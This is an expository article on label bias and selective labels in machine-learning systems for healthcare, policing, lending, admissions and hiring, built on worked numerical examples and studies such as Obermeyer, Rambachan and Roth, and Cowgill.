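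The evidence comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes the researchers' warning that the findings might not apply elsewhere. But the researchers argued that the mechanism is probably common, since using cost as a stand-in for need was standard in the industry. The study also doesn't show how much healthier the patients who missed out would have been in the programme.

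The count of chronic conditions can also miss illness, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. People who have trouble getting care are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses. If that was true of the Black patients in the sample, the real gap in health was larger than the one measured. The researchers also used laboratory results and vital signs, which depend less on a doctor's judgment, though someone still has to order the lab tests.

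### Checking whether a measure is valid

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) recommend that people who build prediction systems use the methods social scientists have long applied to this kind of problem. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as medical need or a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, and construct validity is how well the resulting measurements capture it. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, not a test that a measure passes or fails.

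They divide validity into several questions. One is whether the measure captures all of the construct and nothing else. Cost fails this test because it depends on access to care as well as on health. Another is whether the measurements predict related facts that were not used to create them. Cost fails this test too, since Black and white patients with similar predicted costs had different levels of health.

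A third question is whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement can be falsely reassuring. Two scores that are both based on cost will agree with each other because they share the same flaw, so their agreement would not show an auditor that either one is valid.

Some failures can be found without a second measure. The British benefits system Universal Credit calculated a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month period that started when the person applied. Someone who earned £1,000 a month, and received it on 30 March and again on 29 April, could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month and so lose benefits, even though every deposit in the records was correct. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers might have found the fault by checking whether a claimant's calculated income changed when the period began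 on a different day.

Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that validity is too narrow a test, because it shows whether a measure captures a construct but not whether that construct is the right one to aim at. In the care programmes, for example, health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. But someone with an advanced disease may need a great deal of care and gain little from an extra appointment. Even a perfect measure of illness would not show who would benefit most, just as a customer's risk of leaving does not show how much an offer would reduce that risk.

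### Arrests as a record of offending

COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a person as a reoffender if the police arrest them again within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this measure leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. These errors matter more because they affect some groups more than others.

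There is good evidence that arrests and speeding tickets do not reflect offending equally across groups and neighbourhoods. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite research from Seattle in which the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people delivering drugs. The Seattle researchers estimated who was delivering drugs from surveys and direct observation. Another study measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for actual speeding.

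Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding a feature can make a model worse when the label is biased. Developers often assume that it can only help, since a model can ignore a useless feature. Suppose the police make an arrest for one in five offences in a heavily patrolled district and for one in ten in a lightly patrolled one. A person with two arrests last year then committed about 10 offences if they live in the heavily patrolled district and about 20 if they live in the other. Suppose also that the average person with a record commits 10 offences a year in both districts, and that each of these two people moves halfway towards that average. Next year, the person in the heavily patrolled district will commit 10 offences, leading to 2 arrests, and the person in the lightly patrolled district will commit 15, leading to 1.5 arrests on average.

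A model that uses the district will correctly predict more arrests for the person in the heavily patrolled district, even though that person commits fewer offences. A model that uses only the number of past arrests will give both people the same score. It predicts arrests less accurately, but it does not give the higher score to the person who commits fewer offences.

Their general result applies to a feature that, with the other features held fixed, rises with the label and falls with the target, or the reverse. If the prediction depends linearly on that feature, leaving it out improves predictions of the target. If the error in the label is purely random, the usual advice holds and extra features help.

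They also tried this on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. They started with a model that used age and past arrests, then added whether each arrest took place in a heavily policed area. No dataset records who really offends, so they had to simulate offending. Whether the model should include the area depended on how they assumed place and offending were related. The arrest records could not show how the two were related, and they become still harder to interpret if past arrests determine where the police patrol next.

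### Two explanations for the same gap

Suppose a bank's records show that 80 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women repaid their loans. The gap could reflect historical bias. If employers in the area pay women less, ten more women than men may have been unable to repay, and the records would be accurate.

The gap could also be label bias. Suppose that in each group 70 people paid on time and 10 paid a week late. Clerks waived the deadline for the late men but recorded the late women as having defaulted. The bank got its money back from 80 people in each group, but its records show 80 men and 70 women repaying, as before. A model's estimate that women have a 70 percent chance of repaying is correct if wages caused the gap, but ten points too low if the clerks caused it.

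*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* simulates both situations with 100,000 borrowers at a time. Each borrower has a repayment score S, which depends on their resources R (such as salary), the part of the city they live in Q, and chance. A is 1 for women and 0 for men, and β sets the strength of the bias. With historical bias, the real score is

S = R − 2Q − βA + noise

With label bias, the real score has no term for sex, but the recorded one does:

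S = R − 2Q + noise

recorded S = S − βA + more noise

In both cases, the records list a borrower as having repaid if the score is above average. Substituting the equation for S into the one below it gives a recorded score with the same form as the score under historical bias, plus extra noise. If the noise under historical bias were larger by the right amount, the two tables would be statistically identical. The cases would then differ only in whether βA is part of the borrower's real ability to repay or just part of the record of it.

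The thesis trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on each table. Without bias in the data, the model classified 86 percent of borrowers correctly and approved 43 percent of each group. As label bias grew, its scores still matched the recorded repayments but became steadily worse at predicting real ones. Methods that equalise error rates between men and women mostly failed, because they counted errors against the biased record. A developer who relied on these methods would have judged the model fair and accurate when it was neither.

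Approving men and women at equal rates completely removed the effect of label bias. With historical bias, the same step reduced accuracy because it ignored a real difference in repayment. A bank therefore has to know which bias it has before it can tell how equal approval rates would affect accuracy. The first result also depends on the simplifying assumption that the clerks treated all women alike. According to the thesis, equal approval rates would work less well if the clerks were strict with women on low salaries and lenient with women on high ones.

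The bank can't find the answer in its own table, because

recorded gap = gap in the target + gap in the average error

A recorded gap of 10 points between men and women could be a real difference of 10 with no measurement error, an error of 10 with no real difference, or a real difference of 4 plus an error of 6. Women could even be better borrowers by 5 points, with an error of 15 hiding it. The table records only the total, so adding more rows would not separate the real difference from the error.

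To separate the two parts, the bank needs a measure of repayment that doesn't depend on the clerks. It could use the dates the money arrived and apply the same deadline to everyone. The hospital study used blood tests in a similar way, and the research on speeding used mobile phone data. Evidence that women in the area earn less would make a real gap more plausible, but the clerks could still be unfair as well. Any outside measure also needs checking, because its own errors may differ between groups. Such a measure can be especially hard to find for hiring records, because the label is often the employer's own past decision.

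### Which data biases do the most damage

Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels can do more harm than leaving people out of the training data, and their tests also show how much the damage varies. For each dataset, they measured how often the model correctly identified people whose true label was favourable, then took the difference between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. A diagnosis counts as favourable because it leads to treatment. The table shows this gap in five of their tests, before and after they removed the disadvantaged group from the training data or changed its favourable labels. The last column shows how well the other features reveal group membership, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for certainty.

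| Dataset and groups | No added bias | Group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Local crime rates, by ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

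Changing a fifth of women's favourable labels in the income data did as much damage as removing every woman from it, but changing all of the labels in the employment data had little effect on the gap.

Proxies account for much of this contrast, because a model that cannot tell the groups apart lowers its predictions for everyone. When the researchers removed the features most closely linked to the group, one after another, wrong labels widened the gap less. In the employment data, the model became worse at identifying people in both groups, so the gap stayed small. A small gap is therefore poor evidence that the labels are accurate.

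They also combined the two biases and concluded that when a fifth of a group's favourable labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. The evidence for this is thin. In the comparison by marital status, leaving out the disadvantaged group narrowed the gap by 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across repeated runs, but it also narrowed the gap by 0.07 when no labels were wrong. In most of the other tests, the change was smaller than its standard deviation.

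### Looking for a distorted label

Evidence from outside the data is expensive, so researchers have looked for warning signs within it. Ceccon and colleagues propose checking whether a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases less well in one group than in the other. This suits their experiments, in which they changed one group's labels without regard to the other features and so made its records less consistent. Clerks who applied a stricter deadline to every woman would leave much more consistent records, and someone using this check could easily mistake the effect of that deadline for a real difference between the groups.

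Gulamali and colleagues developed AEquity, a method for comparing several possible labels. They train an autoencoder, a model that compresses records and then tries to reconstruct them, on samples of increasing size from each group. They use the change in reconstruction error as the samples grow to calculate a value that is higher when a group's records are harder to learn. If this value differs greatly between the two groups among patients a label marks as high-risk, the label may be selecting different kinds of people in each group.

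They tested the method on the health costs problem with 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white, about 3 percent of the available data. When total cost defined who was high-risk, the values for Black and white patients differed by 0.47, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.52. The scale is logarithmic with base 2, so one group would need a sample about 39 percent larger than the other. When the number of chronic conditions defined who was high-risk, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so there was no clear difference. The small sample was enough to identify the label that Obermeyer and colleagues' work would recommend.

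This result is promising, but it comes from a problem whose answer was already known. AEquity measures whether the people a label selects are alike, not whether the label is right. If historical bias has made one group's illnesses more varied, even a perfectly accurate label could produce a large difference between groups. Among low-risk patients, Black and white patients still differed when the label was chronic conditions. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot identify the cause of a difference, and that someone still has to find a better label once it has flagged one. They did not look for label bias in their chest X-ray data because they lacked more reliable diagnoses to compare with. Instead, they used AEquity to decide which patients to collect more X-ray data from, which reduced the gaps in accuracy between Black and white patients by 29 to 96.5 percent, depending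 on the diagnosis.

Their third test used a large American health survey to predict deaths. The values for Black and white participants differed by 1.00 when the label was death within one year and by 0.60 when it was death within five years, so they chose five years as the less biased label. But both labels are equally factual. A hospital looking for people in immediate danger would still need the one-year label, while one planning long-term care might prefer the five-year label.

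## Models trained to copy past hiring and admissions decisions

Universities, too, have trained models on their own past decisions. In 2013 the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using a model called GRADE to help select PhD students. Waters and Miikkulainen (*GRADE*, 2013) trained it on the admissions committee's decisions about 1,467 applicants from the previous four years, then used it to score 588 new ones. Professors still looked at every file, but for the strongest and weakest applicants they could check the model's score instead of writing a full review. The developers estimated that this cut reviewing time by at least 74 percent.

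They also tried adding gender, ethnicity and national origin as features. The model gave all three zero weight, which they took as a sign that the department's decisions "are based on academic merit". That conclusion is too strong, because GRADE's training method pushes a weight to zero unless the feature clearly improves the predictions, and it kept only 58 of 427 features. If the recommendation letters already carried some information about gender, adding gender as a separate feature might not have improved the predictions, even if the committee was prejudiced.

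The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, Texas Standard reported. Yasmeen Musthafa, a physics PhD student who had criticised the system on Twitter, told Inside Higher Ed, "Humans are encoding their own biases into these algorithms". Showing that this happened with GRADE would require comparing the committee's decisions with fair ones, and the department had no record of what fair decisions would have been. Joachims and co-authors have since trained a model on past decisions at a selective American institution, using 13,248 applications, and proposed it as a replacement for sorting applicants by test scores.

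Musthafa's worry is usually called bias inheritance, meaning that the more past decision-makers disfavoured a group, the more a model trained on their decisions will disfavour it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) proves that this occurs in a mathematical model of police searches. If an algorithm learns to predict whom officers will search, it will recommend searching more African Americans as the officers become more biased against them. The proof establishes the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on what information the algorithm has about each person's group.

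### An experiment with a known bias

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured the effect using 1,112 real applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, short essays and three letters of recommendation. Admissions officers had given each applicant a score from 4 to 20, with most between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these as the true scores and then distorted them:

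biased score = true score + Z for men

biased score = true score − Z for women

Z is a random number with a mean of b and a standard deviation of 1. If b is 1, a man and a woman who both got 13 points from the officers end up with about 14 and 12, respectively. The researchers raised b in steps from 0 to 2.5 and trained new models on the biased scores at each step.

This bias is artificial, so the experiment cannot show whether the programme's officers favour men. But unlike a bank or an employer, the researchers have the original scores and know exactly how large the distortion is. The applicants and their documents stay the same as b rises, so if the model's preference for men grows with b, the labels must be the cause.

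The models needed numerical input, so Isley and colleagues used an OpenAI program to turn each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises a text so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The embeddings and some structured data gave about 1,000 features per applicant. The researchers left out gender and other demographic columns because a university probably could not legally use them. They then fitted ridge regression, a method that adds up weighted features and penalises large weights, and tested it on applications not used to fit it.

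A correspondence experiment measured each model's bias. Language models wrote a male and a female version of every application, changing pronouns, titles such as "Mr.", family roles such as "daughter", and memberships such as fraternities. The applicant's name was also replaced with that of a past applicant of the chosen gender from the same country. The bias is the average score of the male versions minus the average score of the female versions, so a positive number means the model favours men.

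### How much of the bias comes back

Let R stand for all the features that the model has for an application, and let π(R) be the share of men among applicants with those features. A well-fitted model predicts the average label. Since men's labels are too high by b on average and women's are too low by b, that average is

(average true score for R) + π(R) × b − (1 − π(R)) × b

or, more simply,

(average true score for R) + b × (2π(R) − 1)

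The model adds b points if only a man could have sent the application (π = 1) and subtracts b points if only a woman could have (π = 0). For applications in between, the adjustment depends on how strongly the features indicate one gender.

Suppose π is 0.95 for the male version of an application and 0.04 for the female version. With b = 1, the model adds 0.90 points to the male version and takes 0.92 from the female version, a difference of 1.82. Averaging such differences over all applicants gives the researchers' result:

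model's bias = (bias on the true scores) + 2b × (average π of male versions − average π of female versions)

The expression in the last brackets measures how strongly the features reveal gender. It would be 0 if changing the names and pronouns made no difference to π, and 1 if it turned a certain woman into a certain man. Isley and colleagues estimate it at 0.91. The bias on the true scores, which is what a model shows when b is 0, was −0.64, a slight preference for women. With b = 1 the formula therefore gives

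−0.64 + 2 × 1 × 0.91 = 1.18

The distortion put equally qualified men and women 2 points apart, and the model learned 1.82 of those points. The original preference for women hides part of this learned bias. If b were about 0.35, the two would cancel and a correspondence experiment would find no bias, even though the labels would still put women 0.7 points behind equally qualified men.

The derivation assumes that the distortion depends only on gender, which would be false if an officer marked down mothers but not other women. The derivation also describes a perfectly fitted model, but the measured bias of the ridge models still followed the formula closely. The bias of the random forests followed it less closely but also rose with b.

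Isley and colleagues then imagined that the programme admitted the 20 percent of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As b rose, the share of women among those admitted fell steeply and was close to zero when b was 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men took the places of more qualified women.

A rough calculation shows why the effect is so severe at the top. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply and their scores follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a model trained with b = 1 raises the men's scores by 0.91 and lowers the women's by the same amount, women get only about a fifth of the places. With b = 2.5, they get just over 1 percent. A distortion that large, 5 points on a scale where most people fall within a range of 7, is probably more extreme than most real prejudice.

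The result does not depend on the officers' scores being right. The researchers repeated the test with the first-year grades of students who enrolled in 2024, raising the men's grades and lowering the women's, and models based on embeddings again selected fewer women as the distortion grew. They found the same pattern when they gave the advantage to white applicants instead of men. However, all the data came from one master's programme.

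Real prejudice can pass into a model too. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent American employers 40,208 fictitious résumés that were comparable except for age. Employers called back 19 percent of the applicants aged about 30, but 14 percent of those aged about 50 or 65. Sariola and colleagues trained a random forest on these callbacks. Among applicants whom no employer had called back, the model wrongly predicted callbacks for young applicants about 4 percentage points more often than for older ones. It was poor at predicting callbacks overall, but it still picked up the preference for youth. Age was one of the model's features, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have picked up this preference without it.

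### Signs of gender in anonymous applications

Removing the column failed in the admissions experiment because the rest of the application gave the same information. Isley and colleagues checked this by training a model to predict gender from the embeddings. It reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 99.6 percent, meaning that, given a randomly chosen man and woman, it would rate the man as more likely to be male 99.6 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent.

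The letters reveal gender when they call the applicant "she", so the researchers made a neutral version of each application, replacing "he" or "she" with "they" and the name with a placeholder. The AUC fell only to 81.3 percent. A model trained on the neutral versions shows no bias in the correspondence experiment, because these replacements make the male and female versions of an application identical. But like the earlier hiring model with no column for names, it can still favour men through other signs of gender that remain.

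The AUC also does not show how much bias will come back. When the researchers switched to a different embedding program, the AUC was almost as high, at 98.2 percent, but changing the signs of gender moved π by only 0.67 instead of 0.91. With b = 1, the inherited part of the measured bias would be 1.34 points instead of 1.82. More of the information about gender may have come from parts of the application that the researchers had not changed, in which case the experiment would have missed some of the bias.

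Ordinary résumés contain many such proxies. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, lists postcodes, universities and use of language. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, looked for them in 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms. They matched each man with a woman whose degree, field, skills and experience were similar, so that a model could not succeed just by noticing that men and women do different jobs. A simple model that counted words predicted gender with an AUC of 0.85. Removing names, words such as "waitress", and hobbies lowered this to 0.75, but a more advanced language model reached 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. It associated words such as "forklift" and "overhauled" with men, and words such as "ballet" and "volunteered" with women.

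Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted more and more of the words that most revealed gender. This lowered the gender model's AUC to about 0.7 before a second model, which predicted callbacks, began to get worse. Deleting 40,000 words lowered the AUC to 0.54 but left too little text for the callback model to work. These figures may understate how well gender could still be predicted, because the researchers did not retrain the gender model after each deletion. A model trained on the shortened résumés might have detected signs of gender that the original missed.

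Software that writes résumés can also add signs of gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave language models 30 real but anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company, each combined with 40 invented names. They then removed the names from the finished résumés and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still tell whether the name had been male or female, with an AUC of 0.90 for résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 0.92 for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both models used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to write *Fachmann*, one of the gendered titles the researchers had to neutralise, and Gemini often wrote *Profi*. The qualifications were identical, so these differences came from the models.

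In the same test, the classifier did little better than chance at predicting ethnicity, measured as whether a name had been German or Turkish, with AUCs from 0.50 to 0.54 for the main models tested. The strength of a proxy therefore has to be measured for each group and each kind of document. Leininger and colleagues also caution that predictable gender is not evidence of discrimination. In Isley and colleagues' formula, the inherited part is b multiplied by a measure of how visible gender is, so it is 0 if the labels are fair, because b is then 0.

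### A penalty without prejudiced labels

However, a model trained on fair labels can still be biased. The preference of 0.64 points for women appeared before Isley and colleagues had distorted anything. They attribute this to information the model lacked. Suppose a programme awards 2 points for public service, to men and women alike, and 62 percent of the women who apply have done it but only 30 percent of the men. If the features leave out public service, the model can still use gender to predict it. The model will then add 1.24 points (62 percent of 2) for an applicant who appears to be a woman and 0.60 (30 percent of 2) for one who appears to be a man, a difference of 0.64 points in favour of women even though every label is fair.

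The averages for men and women are correct in this example, but individual scores are not. A man who has done public service gets 0.60 of the 2 points he earned, and a woman who has done none gets 1.24 points. If public service were more common among men, the model would penalise signs of being a woman instead.

For models that add up weighted features, the researchers write the bias as

Σ (average change in feature j between the female and male versions) × (weight of feature j)

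A feature contributes to gender differences in a model's predictions only if it varies with signs of gender and carries weight in the prediction. It can gain that weight from labels that reflect prejudice or from a correlation with something relevant that the training data omits. Economists call the second case omitted variable bias. Isley and colleagues suggest that it might explain why Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Their earlier draft, from May 2026, had linked this behavior to biased hiring data.

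Their own data support this explanation well but not conclusively. When they gave the model more of the information that admissions officers use, including details of past academic performance that the embeddings captured poorly, the preference for women almost disappeared. After they adjusted for 396 such criteria, the officers scored men only 0.17 points higher than women, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.41. But the original estimate of −0.64 was imprecise, with a margin of error of 0.56. Some of the criteria also measure how warmly the letters recommend the applicant. If the letter writers praise men more than equally good women, adjusting for their praise would hide the prejudice.

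GRADE's zero weights could also have hidden prejudice, because the model had no data on applicants' publications or awards, their recommenders' reputations, or what they had studied as undergraduates. If women were stronger than men on these points, leaving them out would have pushed the model towards favouring women. A prejudiced committee would have pushed it the other way, and the two effects could have cancelled, leaving a weight of zero on gender.

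People make similar guesses when information is withheld from them. Liu (2024) examines American rules that forbid employers to ask about criminal records, salary history or credit scores until late in the hiring process. Lawmakers hoped the rules would help minority and female candidates, but studies suggest that racial and gender disparities remain. Liu argues that the rules wrongly assume people will not think about information they have not been given.

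### Telling the two causes apart

A developer needs to know the cause to repair the model. If relevant information is missing, the developer should add it, but adding features can make the model worse if the labels are biased, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed for arrests. Isley and colleagues saw this in their admissions data, where adding the embeddings to the officers' criteria made the model better at predicting the biased scores but worse at predicting the true ones.

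A correspondence experiment on the model cannot identify the cause of its preference. A preference for men of 1.18 points could come from labels with b = 1 combined with missing information that favours women by 0.64 points, or equally from fair labels combined with missing information that favours men by 1.18 points.

A useful test is to add the relevant facts that the decision-makers had, retrain the model and repeat the experiment. If missing information caused the preference, it should shrink towards zero. If the labels reflect prejudice, much of the preference should remain as long as the model can detect gender. The test works only if the new facts don't carry the same prejudice. If an employer adds ratings from the managers whose decisions are in question, the preference may disappear only because the ratings carry the managers' prejudice.

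Researchers can also run the experiment on the people who make the decisions, as in the study of age and callbacks. If reviewers give the male and female versions of an application the same score, prejudice against those signs of gender is probably not the cause. If the scores differ, the labels are biased against individual applicants, but the reviewers may be making the same kind of guess as the model, using gender to fill in missing facts. Giving reviewers a fuller application would help show whether they are guessing in this way.

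A large employer might be able to test whether a hiring model inherited bias from its reviewers by comparing two teams' decisions. Suppose the employer assigns applications to the teams at random, and one team is known to be harder on women. The employer could train a separate model on each team's decisions, using the same features. If the teams value the same qualifications, missing information should affect both models alike, so a larger penalty for women in the model trained on the harsher team's decisions would suggest that it inherited that team's bias. If the penalties are equal, both teams might still share a prejudice.

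Students' later grades are a check on the scores that does not rely on the reviewers' opinions. If women the reviewers scored at 13 later get better grades than men with the same score, the scores probably understate the women's ability. But a university has grades only for the students it admitted, and a committee that set a higher bar for women will have selected them differently from the men.

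## How selection into the records can reverse, reduce or create bias

An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them, so its performance records are selective labels, meaning outcomes that are known only for the people who were chosen. Such records complicate the saying "bias in, bias out", because a manager who is prejudiced against women may hire only the most outstanding of them, and the records will then show women performing very well.

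### One manager, three models

Suppose an employer rates performance as 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a quarter of the male applicants and a quarter of the female applicants would perform at each level. The application files are identical except for a column for sex, so they can't be used to predict performance, but the manager can judge it correctly in an interview. The manager hires every man who would perform at level 1 or above, but only the women who would perform at level 3. Out of 100 men and 100 women, the manager hires 75 men and 25 women.

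A developer could train a model on the people who were hired, using their performance as the label. The hired men perform at levels 1, 2 and 3, averaging 2, while the hired women all perform at level 3. The model therefore predicts 2 for men and 3 for women, and an employer that followed it would prefer women. This is bias reversal, in which the more past decision-makers disfavoured a group, the more the model favours it.

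The developer could instead train on all 200 applicants and use the hiring decision as the label. That model predicts that men have a 75 percent chance of being hired and women a 25 percent chance, so it copies the manager's preference.

Another option is to predict performance for all 200 applicants, assigning a score of 0 to everyone the manager rejected. The average label is then 1.5 for men and 0.75 for women, although the true average is 1.5 for both. The zeros are correct for the rejected men, who would all have performed at level 0, but they are too low for 50 of the 75 rejected women.

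The table shows what each model predicts for women as the manager's bar for them rises. The predictions for men stay at 2, 75 percent and 1.5.

| Lowest level at which the manager hires women | Predicted performance, trained on those hired | Predicted chance of being hired | Predicted performance, with the rejected scored as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 100% | 1.5 |
| 1 (same as for men) | 2 | 75% | 1.5 |
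| 2 | 2.5 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 25% | 0.75 |

The top row shows that the reversal can also hurt a group the manager favoured. A manager who hires every woman lowers the average performance of the women in the records, and a model trained on the people hired will then rank men higher.

Hiring software is often trained on labels that pass on recruiters' prejudice. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) write that it is common to predict the recruiter's decision and to give applicants who were never interviewed a score of 0.

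### Why the reversal occurs

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proved the general result. The paper's main theorem applies to models that predict what a police search will find, not whom officers will search.

The theorem has three conditions. Outcomes must exist only for the people the decision-maker selected. The prejudice must act as a different standard for one group, as if hiring a woman carried an extra cost, which economists call taste-based discrimination. And the decision-maker must know something relevant that the model's features leave out, such as how an applicant did in an interview.

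The proof starts with all the women who have the same features and splits the manager's estimate of each one into two parts:

expected performance = average for all women with these features + personal part

The personal part comes from what the manager knows and the file omits. Because the manager hires a woman only if the sum reaches the bar, only women with a high enough personal part enter the records. A model trained on them predicts

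average for all women with these features + average personal part of the women hired

Raising the bar for women removes those with the lowest personal parts, so the average personal part among the remaining women rises or stays the same. The bar for men has not moved, so their predictions do not change. In the example, women average 1.5 and those at level 3 have a personal part of 1.5, so adding the two gives a prediction of 3. The hired men have personal parts of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which average 0.5. Adding this to the men's average of 1.5 gives a prediction of 2.

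Rambachan and Roth write mainly about police searches, where prejudice adds people to the records. Officers who need less suspicion to search a Black pedestrian will search more Black people who carry nothing illegal, so a model trained on the results will rate Black people as less risky. They conclude that if such a model is unfair to Black people, a model trained on the searches of unprejudiced officers would be even more unfair. This second model would recommend searching at least as many Black people as the first, and the same number of white people.

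A reversal can make predictions either more or less accurate. As officers search more Black pedestrians, the records cover a larger share of them, and the model estimates their risk more accurately. In the hiring example, raising the bar increases women's predicted performance from 2 to 3, while their true average stays at 1.5.

The economists applied the theorem to records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They used only searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people. From part of these records, they built a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband. Its features included the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object.

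In the other part, they used these predictions to imitate officers with different levels of prejudice. They kept a search if its predicted risk was above a threshold that depended on race, and treated the rest as if they had never happened. They always kept half the searches, but varied the share that involved Black people from 80 to 95 percent.

Rambachan and Roth then hid the officers' reasons and trained three models that match those in the hiring example. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model that predicted what searches would find placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. The model that predicted whether officers would search someone placed more Black people there, as did the model trained on data that counted everyone not searched as carrying nothing.

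The simulation shows that the reversal can appear in a finite set of real records with ordinary features such as age, build, time and place. The simulated officers were designed to follow the theorem's assumptions, so the simulation does not show that New York's officers behaved this way.

### When the reversal fails

The theorem assumes that outcomes are recorded correctly, and label bias can undo the reversal. Suppose supervisors in the hiring example rate women lower than men for the same work. If they take 1 point off women's ratings, the model predicts 2 for both sexes. If they take off 1.5 points, it predicts 1.5 for women and ranks men higher, although every woman in the records performs at the highest level. In the policing case, officers could cause the same problem by fabricating evidence against Black people or ignoring evidence against white people.

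The reversal also depends on how accurately the decision-maker judges people. Suppose the manager judges men accurately but cannot tell which women would do well, and so hires a quarter of the women at random. The hired women average 1.5 and the hired men 2, so the model prefers men, as the manager did. Rambachan and Roth prove that their result holds under some kinds of random error in the decisions. But they warn that other forms of discrimination, including stereotypes and judgments that are less accurate for one group, may lead to different conclusions.

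Dropping the column for sex would remove the reversal in the example, because the model would predict 2.25 for everyone, the average for the 75 men and 25 women hired. In real files, where other features partly reveal sex, the gap between the groups' average predictions can move in either direction as the prejudice grows. If those features reveal sex completely, the reversal returns in full.

Finally, the theorem applies only if the manager hires someone from the group, so it does not cover the graduates of historically Black colleges in Raghavan and Barocas's example, because the employer had never hired any. Even a few hires may not be enough, since a training method that drops weak signals, as the one behind GRADE did, might ignore three excellent women in a table of several hundred men.

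### How inconsistent recruiters can help an algorithm

A model can inherit bias from recruiters and still treat people better than they do. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) uses a mathematical model and a field experiment to examine when this happens.

In his mathematical model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview. One type of candidate is more likely to pass the interview, but the recruiter is prejudiced against that type and usually picks the other. Sometimes something irrelevant, such as the recruiter's mood or the weather, reverses that choice. The developer sees only who got an offer, so a candidate who was never interviewed counts as a failure, which is the same as scoring rejected applicants as 0.

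Let q be how often the recruiter picks the better type, p₁ that type's chance of passing, and p₀ the other type's chance. The algorithm's estimates are then

better type: q × p₁

other type: (1 − q) × p₀

and it always picks the type with the higher estimate.

Suppose the better type passes 60 percent of interviews and the other type 20 percent. If the recruiter picks the better type 30 percent of the time, the estimates are 0.18 for the better type and 0.14 for the other, and the algorithm picks the better type every time. If the recruiter picks the better type only 20 percent of the time, the estimates are 0.12 and 0.16, and the algorithm never picks it, which leaves the better candidates worse off than they were with the inconsistent recruiter.

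The algorithm switches to the better type when the recruiter picks that type with probability q = p₀ / (p₀ + p₁), which is 25 percent here. If the other type passed 50 percent of interviews instead of 20, the threshold would rise to about 45 percent. A little inconsistency by the recruiter is therefore enough to correct a prejudice when the favored type passes far fewer interviews, but not when the two pass rates are close.

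A model predicts past decisions most accurately when the recruiters were consistent, but consistent recruiters also leave it the least evidence for correcting their prejudice. A developer who looks for data on which the model scores well may therefore avoid the data most useful for correcting that prejudice. Cowgill adds that experts may be a poor source of labels, because research suggests that they are more consistent than other people but also more biased towards their own field.

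Inconsistent choices by the recruiter may not reveal which type is better if the interviewers are prejudiced. In the example, if interviewers overlooked more than two-thirds of the better type's successes, that type would look worse than the other even if the recruiter chose whom to interview at random.

Cowgill's experiment took place at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would get an offer. The algorithm used the text of résumés, including education, work experience and choice of words. Over about a year it scored roughly 40,000 new applicants and flagged about 800 who had at least a 10 percent predicted chance of an offer. The experiment randomly gave about half of them an automatic interview and sent the rest through the usual screening by recruiters. The interviewers did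 not know about the experiment.

The recruiters chose about half of the applicants flagged by the algorithm for interviews on their own. The automatic interviews added another 30 percent, whom the recruiters would have rejected, and most of the rest withdrew. About 37 percent of the applicants added by the automatic interviews passed. They were 14 percent more likely to pass and get an offer than flagged applicants whom the recruiters also chose, and 18 percent more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted.

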